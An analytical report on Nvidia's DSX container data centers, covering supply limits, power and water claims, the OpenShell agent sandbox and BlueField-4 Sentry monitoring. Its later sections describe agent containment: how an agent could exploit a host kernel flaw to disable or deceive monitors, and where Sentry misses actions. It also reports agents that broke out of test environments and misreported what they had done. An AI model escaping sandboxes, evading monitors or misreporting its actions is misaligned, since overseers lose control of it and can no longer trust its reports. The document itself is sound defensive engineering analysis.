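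The growth rates are hard to compare because the starting points differ. The increase in optical modules is fifteenfold mostly because manufacturers make so few today. Substrate capacity is growing most slowly, at about 36% a year, and every large processor needs a substrate. If substrate makers have little spare capacity now, they could limit the number of finished processors however fast packaging grows. Nvidia may also be planning larger chips, which use more substrate each, so 2.5 times the substrate capacity might not produce 2.5 times as many processors. Memory is not on the list, although each graphics processor needs a lot of it.

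These plans also come too late for the first containers. A container due in February 2027 depends on parts that suppliers are making now, so a three-year program will do little for the customer waiting for it. Delivery dates may depend more on the order in which Nvidia and its partners serve their customers, and a ministry buying two containers has less influence over that order than a cloud company buying ten thousand racks.

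Factory integration makes a shortage more disruptive in one respect. On a conventional site, a crew missing one network switch can install the rest of the hall and start using part of it. A partner building a DSX POD has to test the complete unit before shipping it. If the same switch is missing, the partner can either leave seven expensive racks idle in the factory or ship the container unfinished and send someone to do the on-site work that the customer paid to avoid.

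## How the design is meant to save power and water

At the Berlin conference, Nvidia claimed that its power-management software, DSX MaxLPS, can produce the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power. It also claimed that a two-gigawatt DSX site would use 54 million fewer liters of water a day than one with conventional cooling towers. *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (Gibson, 2026) reports both figures, which come from Nvidia's release *European Ecosystem Builds World's Most Efficient AI Factories With NVIDIA DSX*. The figures are for DSX, the wider framework behind the containers, and apply to ordinary buildings as well.

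### How DSX MaxLPS reallocates power

A data center's power supply has a limit, so operators usually reserve for each rack the most power it could ever draw. But racks rarely all peak at once. A graphics processor draws a lot of power while it processes a user's prompt and less while it generates the answer, because it is then waiting for data from memory much of the time. With fixed reservations, the power one rack leaves unused can't go to another. Nvidia gives the example of a 540-kilowatt site where fixed reservations leave 170 kilowatts idle, enough for another rack.

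MaxLPS stands for "Maximum Land Power Shell", where "shell" means the building. Its main program compares the power each processor and rack is using with the amount it is allowed. Every few seconds, it changes processors' power limits to move spare power to those that need it, while keeping the total within the site's power budget. The program is too slow to catch spikes lasting milliseconds, so Nvidia leaves those to the hardware and the electrical protection.

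Lowering a chip's power limit reduces its output proportionally less than its power use. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and its power consumption rises with the square of the voltage, so the last few percent of speed require the most extra power. Operators can get this benefit without MaxLPS by setting a fixed cap, an option Nvidia calls MaxQ. Comparing MaxLPS with well-chosen fixed caps would therefore be the fairest test of how much moving power around adds.

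Idle reservations are only part of the loss. In Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other building equipment use 20 megawatts, and losses in the racks take 10. Another 10 are lost to failures, restarts and saving checkpoints, which leaves 60 for AI work. Moving power between racks makes better use of those 60 megawatts, and warmer coolant reduces the power needed for cooling.

### What the 30% refers to

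Nvidia's release gives no baseline for "up to 30% less power", but it is probably a site that reserves the maximum power for every rack. Nvidia's overview of MaxLPS includes an illustrative case in which one megawatt supports 400 Rubin processors, with 909 kilowatts left for computing after cooling and other overhead. The overview puts the full reservation for a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts, so 909 kilowatts would support four racks, or 288 processors. Going from 288 to 400 processors is a 39% increase, close to Nvidia's other claim of "up to 40% more" processors on the same power. It also reduces the power available to each processor by 28%. The 30% and 40% claims therefore seem to describe the same result.

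If so, the 30% is mostly a saving in reserved power rather than in electricity consumed. Power that a rack reserves but doesn't use was never consumed, so giving it to another rack does not lower the electricity bill.

The energy saving in a test at Nscale's data center in Iceland depends on whether it is calculated from actual consumption or from the reserved power budget. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Says DSX Can Expand Europe’s AI Capacity Within Power Limits* (2026) reports that MaxLPS ran 192 graphics processors on a 264.4-kilowatt budget, compared with 140 under fixed reservations. Output rose 49%, from about 1.08 million tokens per second to 1.62 million, while actual consumption rose 20%, from 166.2 to 198.9 kilowatts. Consumption per token therefore fell 20%, from 0.153 to 0.123 joules, whereas the reserved budget per token fell 33%.

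Some of that 20% may have little to do with power management. Each processor drew 13% less power but also produced 9% more tokens. The test added a third copy of the program that serves the model, and three copies may have fitted 192 processors better than two fitted 140. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 15.7 seconds to produce a first token in the baseline, and that figure rose 17% with MaxLPS.

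Lambda, another company that rents out AI computing, ran 19 servers on a power budget meant for 16. It reported about 24% more tokens and 23% more performance per watt, which works out at 19% less power per token. The table compares these tests with Nvidia's own results.

| Test | Extra processors on the same budget | Power per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Iceland | 37% | 20% less |
| Lambda, B200 servers | 19% | 19% less |
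| Nvidia, GB200 NVL72 | 39% | about 33% less |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 35% | 23% to 29% less |

Nvidia says that Vera Rubin, the system in a DSX POD, improves performance per watt by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, which seems to be based on reserved power. In a test, the company cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without losing output, which is a 1.35-fold increase in output per reserved watt. It is unclear why the test started from 136 kilowatts rather than 227.

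The evidence therefore supports a saving of about a fifth better than one of 30%, at least for electricity consumed. Even the evidence for a fifth comes from two operators that are Nvidia's customers and in which Nvidia has invested. No independent engineer appears to have published a repeat of either test, and EconoTimes points out that the Nscale evaluation did not run the same workload on 30% less power.

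The software is also unfinished. Nvidia offers its main program as a developer preview and tells operators not to use it in production, except in authorized collaborations. Gibson lists eight cloud companies that are exploring it, including CoreWeave and Google Cloud. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot* describes a trial that operators can run, comparing three unmanaged racks with four managed ones on the same power. It recommends treating 40% more computing only as "an experiment starting point". The trial needs enough requests to keep the machines busy, because a fourth rack adds nothing if three can already do all the work.

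### Using the freed power

If each token takes 30% less power, a fixed power supply can support at most 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as many tokens. To produce the extra 43%, the operator has to install more processors. If each container used 30% less power, a 100-megawatt supply would be enough for about 85 DSX PODs instead of 60, so the operator would have to buy about 25 more containers to use the full supply.

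Those containers need prepared places, and Nvidia advises operators to build for the full number of racks from the start, even if they fill only some of the places. This makes sense if the work will shift from training models to answering users' requests, because training keeps power consumption higher and leaves less power to share. An operator who trains models for the whole life of the site could pay for places that stay empty.

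DSX Flex, the part of the framework that responds to the electricity grid, can temporarily reduce a data center's power use when the grid is under strain. In an early trial with Nebius, the UK's National Grid and others, it cut a cluster's power draw by up to 40% during simulated grid events while critical jobs kept running. However, any job that the operator postpones still needs electricity later.

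### Cooling without evaporation

The liquid that cools the chips stays in a closed loop, so a site consumes water only when it releases the heat outdoors. A conventional cooling tower exposes warm water to moving air. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the operator has to replace it. In a dry cooler, as in a car radiator, fans blow air over pipes and the water stays inside them.

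A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the air, but a cooling tower can, because evaporation removes extra heat. On a hot, dry day the difference may be more than 10°C. Operators who need colder water than either can provide use chillers, large refrigeration machines that consume a lot of electricity.

Warmer coolant makes dry cooling practical for more of the year. Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at up to 45°C, which still cools the chips because they run much hotter. If heat needs a 5°C temperature difference to pass from the coolant to the outer water loop, and another 5°C to pass from that loop to the air, dry coolers alone are enough in air of up to 35°C. If the racks needed coolant at 25°C, the limit would be 15°C, and a site in Berlin would need additional cooling for much of the summer.

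Nvidia expects a site in a cool place such as Ireland to need supplementary cooling only in the hottest part of the year. In Arizona, a site might need it for much of the year, with chillers in the hottest weather. The air-cooled equipment has a separate, colder loop, so a site may need a little refrigeration even when the racks need none.

### Checking the 54 million liters

A two-gigawatt site running at full power uses 48 million kilowatt-hours a day, so saving 54 million liters of water a day means saving 1.125 liters per kilowatt-hour.

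Nvidia's figure is physically plausible. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters. Nvidia's figure is three-quarters of that, but a cooling tower also loses some heat by warming the air, and a real site seldom runs at full power all day. For a single DSX POD drawing 1.7 megawatts, the saving would be about 46,000 liters a day.

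Existing data centers use much less water on average than Nvidia's comparison implies. Microsoft reported 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour for its data centers in the year to June 2024, and Amazon reported 0.15 for its cloud business in 2024. At Microsoft's rate, a two-gigawatt site would use about 14 million liters a day, so eliminating that use would save roughly a quarter of what Nvidia claims. These averages include many sites in cool places that blow outside air through the servers, which would not work for racks as dense as the NVL72. Nvidia's figure of 54 million liters a day is a fair estimate of what dry coolers save compared with cooling towers running all year, but it overstates the saving for an operator who would not have built such towers.

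The two-gigawatt site is hypothetical. No operator seems to have published water measurements from a Vera Rubin site with DSX cooling. To be useful, those measurements would need to cover a full year, including a hot summer.

### What dry cooling costs

Air holds little heat, so dry coolers have to move a lot of air. If the air warms by 10°C, a 1.7-megawatt container needs almost 150 cubic meters of it per second. The fans might use 25 to 50 kilowatts, up to 3% of the container's power. They use far less on cool days, when they can run slower, because halving a fan's speed cuts its power use to about an eighth.

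Dry coolers also take up more land than cooling towers. The coolers for one container may well cover as much ground as the container itself, so the containers have to sit farther apart, which makes it harder to keep network links under 500 meters. The noise of hundreds of fans could also be a problem near homes.

Nvidia acknowledges that chillers remain important in hot weather and as a backup, so many operators will have to buy chillers that stand idle for most of the year, and will need enough power to run them. Nvidia's design lets the processors use that power whenever the chillers are off. This makes good use of the supply, but on the hottest afternoons the operator may have to slow the processors down to keep them cool.

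Generating the extra electricity also uses water, because many power stations use evaporative cooling. A nuclear plant with cooling towers consumes roughly 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, while wind and solar power need almost none. If fans add 3% to a site's electricity use and all the extra power comes from such a plant, they add 0.075 liters of water use per kilowatt-hour of computing. Chillers that add 20% would raise that to 0.5 liters while they run. Both figures are well below the 1.125 liters saved, so dry cooling still reduces total water use.

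But Nvidia's "near zero" refers only to cooling water used at the site. Supplying two gigawatts from the same kind of nuclear plant would consume 120 million liters of water a day at the plant, more than twice the claimed saving. The source of the electricity can affect total water use more than the type of cooler does.

### Whether total consumption falls

Operators mostly want MaxLPS so they can run more processors. Lancium, a developer with more than 15 gigawatts of sites in its pipeline, plans to use it to fit up to 40% more computing into the same power, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure*. Nvidia also promotes it as a way to get more computing from the same power. At a site already short of power, power consumption is unlikely to fall and may rise, as it did at Nscale.

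The design could still save electricity elsewhere. If customers needed a fixed number of tokens, the extra output in Iceland would replace output from another data center, and total electricity use would fall. With 20% less power per token, total use would still fall if demand grew by less than 25% in response. Demand for AI has grown much faster than that for other reasons, and cheaper tokens encourage more use. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that software changes alone raised performance per watt on the DeepSeek V4 model by up to five times in a month. Developers are still looking for more power, so a further gain of 20% or 30% will probably lead to more tokens rather than smaller data centers.

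## How the OpenShell software limits what an agent can do

Nvidia's OpenShell is based on the premise that an agent cannot govern itself, so the system around it should set its limits. Nvidia argues that agents may not put safety first while pursuing their goals. OpenShell therefore treats an agent as untrusted for as long as the agent runs, even if it comes from a reputable developer and has behaved well for hours.

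### Limits inside and outside the model

Developers usually limit a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by giving it written instructions, such as never to delete a file without asking. Both depend on the model complying at every step. It usually does, but it can misread an instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or obey a contrary instruction hidden in a web page. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor add their own safeguards. In its launch post for OpenShell, Nvidia calls these valuable but points out that they are still inside the agent.

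OpenShell's limits apply regardless of the model's output. For example, the operating system blocks an agent from opening files outside its permitted folders. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, calls such controls "structurally enforced rather than behaviorally requested". Nvidia compares them to browser tabs, where the browser stops the page in one tab from reading another without relying on either page's code.

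Limits of this kind are also cruder. OpenShell can check whether an agent is sending a file to a permitted address, but not whether the code in the file works. An agent allowed to edit a program can still edit it badly. Only the model's training and instructions guide what it does within the permitted actions, so a company that installs OpenShell still needs a well-behaved model.

### The four parts

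The operator writes a policy, a machine-readable text file that lists what an agent may do. The agent can't use anything the policy doesn't list. Four parts of OpenShell apply the policy.

When a developer starts an agent, the OpenShell gateway creates a sandbox for it and delivers the policy. The gateway can run on the developer's computer or as a shared service that manages many sandboxes and keeps different teams' permissions separate. Anyone who controls the gateway can change the rules for every agent under it, so it needs protection too. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, since version 0.1.6 the gateway starts only after the operator sets up a way to check who is connecting.

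The sandbox holds the agent and restricts its files and processes. On Linux, it uses two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Nvidia's documentation, Landlock confines the agent to the folders in the policy, and seccomp blocks risky requests to the kernel, including those a program could use to gain more privileges. Linux lets a process tighten these restrictions on itself but not loosen them, which fits OpenShell's rule that file and process limits stay fixed for the life of a sandbox. To change them, the operator has to create a new sandbox.

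The supervisor checks where requests leaving the sandbox are going and which program sent them. For common kinds of web traffic, it also checks what the request would do, so it can allow reading and block writing on the same service. In an example on the project's introductory page, the policy for GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, is read-only. A request for a line of text succeeds, while an attempt to post a new issue returns the error "policy_denied". These network rules can change while the agent is running.

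The supervisor also handles credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a service. According to Nvidia's product page, the real credential stays outside the agent's workload, and the supervisor inserts it only after a request has passed the checks. Because the agent never holds the credential, it cannot print it in a report by mistake. OpenShell also controls which models the agent can call, so an operator can keep confidential prompts on the company's own machines.

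Nvidia's descriptions differ on where the supervisor runs. *How OpenShell Works*, from May 2026, places it inside each sandbox workload, where it starts first and then launches the agent as a process with fewer privileges. The October post describes it as running "completely separate to the sandbox". The software may have changed, or the newer wording may be imprecise. The agent should lack the privileges to alter the supervisor in either arrangement, but fuller separation gives more protection if one barrier has a flaw.

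If the supervisor loses contact with the gateway, it keeps the last working configuration. The agent stays under its old limits, but a stricter policy can't take effect until the connection returns.

The policy prover checks whether a policy's permissions stay within the limits the organization has set. It examines the policy itself, whereas the supervisor inspects every request.

### A coding task from start to finish

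Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to correct the user guide for her company's online shop. The guide and the shop's code are in a GitHub repository, a project folder with a record of every change. The policy lets the agent read the repository and download packages (ready-made pieces of code) from one approved address, but not write to GitHub.

The gateway creates the sandbox. The supervisor starts, fetches the policy, applies the file and process limits, and launches the agent.

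The agent then asks GitHub for the repository. The supervisor finds that this program may read from this address, inserts the company's credential and lets the request through. The log records each connection's destination, port, calling program and decision, according to Nvidia's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026). When the agent opens the downloaded files, the sandbox's file rules apply instead. Those reads stay inside the sandbox, so the connection log presumably does not show which files the agent opened.

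To check that the corrected guide displays properly, the agent needs a formatting tool. It requests the package from the approved address, and the supervisor allows and records this as well. The network rule restricts where the package comes from but does not ensure that its code is safe. But that code runs in the agent's sandbox, under the same limits as the agent.

Finally, the agent tries to upload the corrected guide. The policy allows only reading, so the supervisor blocks the upload and records the refusal. With OpenShell's default settings, the agent would have to report that it could not finish.

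Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature that an operator can turn on to let the agent ask for more access. When the feature is on, a refusal includes the program, address and action that lacked permission. The agent uses these details to propose a narrow new rule, such as one that lets a single program change files in the repository's "docs" folder. The gateway stores the proposal, and the developer reviews it from outside the sandbox. If she finds it too broad, she can reject it and send the agent a comment. The agent can give a reason for its request, but that reason can't widen access beyond the rule the developer approves.

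After she approves, the supervisor loads the new policy without restarting the sandbox, and the agent tries the upload again.

| Step | Part that acts | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent | Gateway, then supervisor | Policy loaded |
| Read the repository | Supervisor | Address, program, allowed |
| Open the downloaded files | Sandbox | Probably nothing in the connection log |
| Fetch the package | Supervisor | Address, program, allowed |
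| Try to upload the guide | Supervisor | Address, program, action, denied |
| Ask for write access | Gateway and prover, then the developer | Proposal, then approval or rejection |
| Upload the guide | Supervisor | New policy loaded, request allowed |

Project member zredlined (2026) published the log of a similar run in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tried to add a file to a GitHub repository and was refused. It submitted a proposal four seconds later, and the upload succeeded 14 seconds after the refusal. A script approved the proposal in place of a human, so the run shows that the steps work together but gives little indication of how long they take in an office. The agent uses no tokens while it waits for approval.

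Human review could still become a bottleneck. If a thousand agents each made ten requests a day and each review took one minute, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. The same draft therefore adds a mode in which the gateway approves some proposals automatically. In the demonstration, the agent also asked to read a public file that needed no credential, and the new policy took effect 0.7 seconds after the proposal.

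In automatic mode, which is off unless an operator chooses it, the prover sends a proposal to a human if the proposal would let a program use a credential in a new place or for a new kind of action. It does the same if a credential would be within reach of traffic that the supervisor cannot inspect, or if the program could reach the internal addresses that supply credentials to cloud machines. One reviewer noticed that the software accepted a misspelled name for the mode and silently kept requiring human approval. The error left the safer setting in place, but the operator would not have known why nothing was being approved automatically, and the developer changed the software to reject the misspelling.

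### How the prover checks a policy

Let P be the set of actions that a policy allows, and let C, the ceiling, be the set of actions that the organization is willing to allow at all. The policy is acceptable if every action in P is also in C, written P ⊆ C.

The prover looks for a counterexample, an action *a* for which

*a* ∈ P and *a* ∉ C.

If the check finds an action that the policy allows but the ceiling forbids, the policy exceeds the ceiling, and the reviewer can see that action. If the check proves that no such action exists, the policy is within the ceiling (P ⊆ C).

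Suppose the online shop's ceiling lets agents read the whole repository but change only the files in "docs". An agent proposes a rule that would let it change any file. The prover might return the counterexample "change payments.py", which the policy would allow but the ceiling does not. The developer then narrows the rule to "docs". A counterexample would now have to be a change to a file both inside and outside "docs", which is impossible, so the policy passes.

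The prover has to do this by analyzing the rules, because there are too many possible actions to try each one. A file path of 100 characters, with 70 possible symbols for each, has more than 10¹⁸⁴ variants. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, explains how to express an OpenShell policy as logical formulas and give them to Z3, a Microsoft program that determines whether any values could make a set of formulas true together. Here the formulas represent the conditions "the policy allows this action" and "the ceiling does not". Watson builds on earlier work at Amazon Web Services, where engineers applied proofs to the policies that control access to cloud accounts and storage.

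This kind of solver can also fail to reach an answer if the rules are complicated enough. Partly for this reason, Nvidia is now adopting Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists decidable comparison among Cedar's advantages, meaning that a procedure exists that always ends with a correct yes or no.

For automatic approvals, the prover in the May draft instead compares the proposed policy with the current one and looks for new risks. This catches a sudden jump in access, but a long series of small, harmless-looking additions could give an agent much more access than anyone intended. A ceiling limits the total access because it stays fixed when the policy changes.

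### What a proof leaves open

A successful proof covers every action that the prover's model of the policy can express, which no amount of testing could do. But it only shows that the policy stays within the organization's ceiling. If the ceiling lets agents delete customer records, a policy that allows this will pass. Setting a good ceiling requires someone to predict what agents will legitimately need, and an organization tired of interruptions may set it so high that the proof rules out very little.

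The model can also leave out details that matter. On its product page, Nvidia promises a check of "modeled permissions", and the May draft described a change with no findings as "provably safe under the model". The prover could then detect whether a program had access to a credential, but not whether the credential allowed writing or only reading, which the developers left for later. This omission is mostly an inconvenience, because the prover may send a harmless request to a human.

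Subset checking also considers actions one at a time. Reading a confidential report and posting to a public forum may each be fine, but a company would not want an agent to post right after reading the report. Raman describes Cedar as a path to temporal policies, which take the order of events into account. These could cover such a case, but in November Nvidia presented them only as a future feature.

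Finally, the proof covers the policy but not the software that enforces it. If a bug in the supervisor let through a request that the policy forbids, the agent would exceed its limits even though P ⊆ C was still true. Like any software built partly from other people's code, OpenShell can inherit vulnerabilities, and version 0.1.7 updated components with known ones. Nvidia's separate Sentry software is there partly in case an agent gets past the software boundary.

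### Origin, license and release status

OpenShell first appeared in March 2026 as part of NemoClaw, a package that also includes some of Nvidia's own AI models. At the time, Ashley listed three enforcement parts, which were a sandbox, a policy engine and a router for requests to models, and did not include the policy prover.

Nvidia described an early version of OpenShell, 0.0.36, as "Alpha software" meant for "one developer, one environment, one gateway". Version 0.0.41 added agent-driven policy management on 14 May, according to Nvidia (2026). The company announced version 0.1.0 on 28 September (Blanco, 2026, *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA*). A day later, Nvidia's documentation listed 0.1.2 as the latest release and included instructions for running OpenShell on large clusters. Versions 0.1.6 and 0.1.7 followed on 27 October and 3 November.

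The OpenShell Reference Architecture has been available since 21 October, according to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026). It also supports Windows through a Microsoft system for isolating programs.

OpenShell's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone, including Nvidia's competitors, use, change and sell the software. It also lets outsiders inspect the code that enforces the limits, which they cannot do with the training of most commercial models. On 9 November, the day of Raman's post, Nvidia announced that it had donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The foundation accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, a name that refers to the earliest stage of membership and not to isolating agents.

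Nvidia provides the software "AS IS", without a warranty, so a company that relies on it has to test it or pay someone else to guarantee it. A version number below 1.0 commonly means that software may still change in ways that disrupt existing users. Version 0.1.7, for example, moved the audit log to a new format, so companies whose tools expected the old one had to adapt those tools to read their agents' records again.

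## What the Vera and BlueField-4 hardware adds

OpenShell enforces its limits largely on the same machine that runs the agent. The OpenShell Reference Architecture adds hardware to run agents faster and to monitor them from outside that machine. Vera Rubin systems run the model, Vera CPUs run OpenShell along with the agent's harness and tools, and BlueField-4 runs Sentry.

### How a request travels through the hardware

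If the agent that corrects the online shop's user guide runs on this hardware, its harness runs on a Vera processor and puts the task and the guide's text into a request to the model. The request leaves through BlueField-4, which, according to Nvidia's post on Sentry (2026), sits on the machine's only path to the model. There, Sentry's DOCA Tower decrypts the request and checks it against the operator's rules. Sentry can also check that the agent's software is an approved version by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files.

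If the request passes, the Rubin graphics processors generate a reply, which returns through BlueField-4. Tower inspects traffic in both directions, so it can check the reply too. The harness reads the reply and finds an instruction to download a formatting tool. OpenShell's supervisor checks the download against the policy, and the traffic again goes through BlueField-4. Vera then runs the tool, and the harness sends the result to the model in a new request.

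DOCA Argus, another part of Sentry, uses BlueField-4 to read the memory of the agent's machine. Tower can identify where a message is going, and Argus adds information about the program that sent it.

The model does not have to run on Rubin. Nvidia's diagram of the architecture includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a company may use their models over the internet. The company's requests would still pass through BlueField-4, but someone else's computers would generate the replies.

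Because Tower decrypts the traffic, BlueField-4 handles confidential prompts in readable form. An attacker who broke into BlueField-4 could read the messages of every agent on the machine, so BlueField-4 itself needs careful protection.

### Why agents need so many central processors

Starting a sandbox takes central-processor time, as every tool call does, and the model has to wait for the result. A processor has many cores, each running its own stream of instructions, but extra cores do little to speed up a step that runs on only one. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* concludes that the loop needs faster cores rather than more of them. More cores help when an operator wants to run more agents or when an agent starts helper agents, since each helper needs its own sandbox.

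The graphics processors can serve other users while one agent's tool runs. But the system has to keep the intermediate results of that agent's conversation until the tool finishes, either in the graphics processors' memory or somewhere slower. Nvidia argues that faster sandboxes reduce the demand on memory and keep the graphics processors busier.

Nvidia designed a rack of up to 256 Vera processors for operators with many agents, and says it supports more than 22,500 environments at once. Each Vera has 88 cores, so a full rack has 22,528, or about one per environment. The 252 Vera processors in a DSX POD have almost as many cores, 22,176, but they also have to supply the graphics processors with data.

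### How much faster Vera is

Nvidia claims that Vera performs important agent tasks up to twice as fast as x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make. Gibson reports the claim without "up to," which makes it stronger. In a datasheet, Nvidia lists Vera as 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as an unnamed x86 processor at compiling code, analyzing code and running Python programs.

Nvidia presents CoreWeave's measurements with the Reference Architecture. Sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on an x86 processor, agents completed their loop 1.8 times as fast, and one rack supported over 11,000 environments at once. In its summary, Nvidia calls the other processor "a leading x86 CPU" and does not describe the agents' task, so an outsider could not repeat the test from the summary.

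CoreWeave's rack figure is about half of Nvidia's. CoreWeave may have used half as many Vera processors (128, with 11,264 cores in total), or it may have given each environment two cores. *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) reports that in early October CoreWeave was still planning to offer Vera processors separately from its other systems, so its figures probably come from trials rather than from customers' daily work.

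DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for customers, published a better-documented comparison of Vera with AMD's Turin and two generations of Intel processors, Granite Rapids and Sapphire Rapids. It limited each processor to 20 cores and discarded any run that used more. It also chose its main measure before testing Vera, so it couldn't pick a flattering one afterward. Vera completed the steps between model calls 2.2 times as fast as the x86 baseline.

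Comparing equal numbers of cores is a good way to measure how long one agent waits, but a buyer pays for whole processors. AMD sells Turin processors with up to 192 cores. If each of Vera's 88 cores were 2.2 times as fast as a Turin core, Vera would do the work of about 194 Turin cores, roughly matching the total output of the 192-core processor.

Nvidia's own comparison of 100-megawatt data centers involves the same trade-off. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026) claims that Vera runs 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 processor, and runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. These are two different processors, and Coutand gives no figure for agents per watt against the efficient one, where Vera's advantage is probably smallest.

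Other customers report similar gains. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, started sandboxes 1.9 times as fast as on its existing x86 servers and completed software tests 1.5 times as fast, according to Futurum Group. Under heavy load, Modal, a cloud company, completed up to twice as many tasks as on a comparable Granite Rapids server, according to EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026). Modal will still keep x86 processors in its fleet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput*.

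Daytona, which sells sandboxes for agents, is the outlier. Coutand reports that it brought 1,000 sandboxes online in 10.8 seconds on Vera, apparently compared with 88.4 seconds on x86. Faster cores probably don't account for all of this roughly eightfold difference.

All these companies use Vera or plan to, and Nvidia promotes their results. Press tests are more mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* found that Vera led in Python and had unmatched memory bandwidth. It judged that Nvidia's claims "aren't full of hot air", but noted that no standard test yet measures CPUs on a complete agent task. The benchmarking site Phoronix found Vera only about 11% faster than AMD's EPYC on average over a selected set of programs, according to Digital Applied (2026). A gain of 1.5 to 2 times therefore seems plausible for agents' tools, but ordinary software will probably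 gain less.

### What a 1.8-fold faster loop saves

If CoreWeave's 1.8-times speedup applies to the whole loop, including the time the model spends generating tokens, a one-hour task would take about 33 minutes (60 ÷ 1.8).

If it covers only the central processor's part, the saving depends on how much of the hour that part takes up. Let *s* be its share of the original time. The task then takes

60 × (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ 1.8) minutes.

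| Share of the hour spent on tools and sandboxes | New length of the task | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
| 50% | 47 minutes | 1.3 times as fast |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 1.6 times as fast |
| 100% | 33 minutes | 1.8 times as fast |

A faster central processor would save a lot of time for an agent that mostly runs software tests, but hardly any for one that mostly writes text. It also becomes more valuable as models run faster. If Rubin halves the time the model needs, the tools take up a larger share of the remaining time.

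Faster sandbox startup matters mainly to operators who start many sandboxes. If a start takes one second instead of three, an hour-long task in a single sandbox finishes two seconds sooner. A job that starts 200 helper agents one after another, each in its own sandbox, finishes almost seven minutes sooner.

### Why the monitor has its own processor

OpenShell relies on the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the agent. An agent that exploited a flaw in that kernel could take over the host, then disable any monitoring program there or feed it false information. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, which has its own processor cores, memory and operating system, so an agent that controls the host does not automatically control Sentry.

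Nvidia (2026) argued for this separation in September, after several leading AI companies reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. Some of the agents also misreported what they had done, so an operator who relied on their accounts would have been misled. Sentry instead keeps its records on BlueField-4.

Cloud companies face a similar problem when they rent out whole machines, because the customer then controls the host's operating system. Nvidia's BlueField Astra feature moves the network controls to BlueField-4, where the customer can't tamper with them.

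Because BlueField-4 is on the path to the model, Sentry can also stop an agent by blocking that path, so that the harness receives no further instructions. But a script that the agent started earlier might still be running on Vera, so a full quarantine also has to stop that script or cut its other connections.

Sentry can also miss harmful actions. Tower inspects messages that pass through BlueField-4, but deleting a file on the host sends no message. Argus, which inspects the host's memory, may detect the program that deleted the file, but an attacker who controls the host could try to make that memory look normal. Sentry may also have bugs. It adds protection because an attacker has to defeat two separate systems. Nvidia still calls software limits essential.

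### What "milliseconds" measures

According to Gibson, Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent in milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. Nvidia's OpenShell post applies this figure to violations that Sentry has already detected, so it covers the time to isolate the agent but not the time to detect a problem, which can be much longer.

Misbehavior is quick to recognize when it breaks a clear rule, as when an agent contacts a forbidden address. It is harder to recognize when an agent misuses legitimate access, for example by copying customer records to an approved storage service. For such cases, Sentry uses AI models that classify the agent's messages and look for changes in its behavior. The models can check each message before letting it through, which slows the agent down, or check messages while they go through, which avoids the delay but lets the agent keep acting in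 the meantime.

Suppose an agent is leaking data at one gigabit per second. If it takes a minute to recognize the leak and 10 milliseconds to isolate the agent, 7.5 gigabytes escape before isolation begins and another 1.25 megabytes escape during it.

Nvidia claims that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that work without installing a program on the host, but it doesn't give a detection time for those tools. On 1 December, Nvidia added that security companies had run their agent-safety models up to 20 times as fast on its Groq 3 LPX system, which would make it more practical to check every message before it goes through.

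Speed does not make a classifier more accurate, though, and a false alarm could interrupt hours of useful work within milliseconds. Nvidia does not appear to have published how often Sentry misses a dangerous action or stops a harmless one.

According to Pogorelec, Nvidia claims that businesses can use ServiceNow's AI Passport to withdraw an agent's access within seconds. But a person or a system first has to decide that the agent should lose access, and a person may take hours to recognize that it should.

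### Which hardware is optional

OpenShell does not require Vera or BlueField-4. Its gateway, supervisor, sandbox and policy prover can run on ordinary x86 computers while the model runs elsewhere. Operators can enforce the same policy without Vera, though the agent's tools may run more slowly. Sentry, which provides monitoring from outside the host, does require BlueField-4. On small machines such as the RTX Spark laptop, protection presumably depends on OpenShell alone.

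Nvidia builds BlueField-4 into the compute trays of both the NVL72 and the Vera rack, so buyers of complete Nvidia racks get the monitoring hardware whether or not they use Sentry. Nvidia says that Sentry on BlueField-4 increases agent capacity by up to 20%. The gain would probably come from BlueField taking over networking and security work that the host would otherwise do, a benefit Nvidia describes elsewhere. For a 20% gain, the host would have to spend about a sixth of its processor time on such work, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 1.2, and hosts that spend less would gain less.

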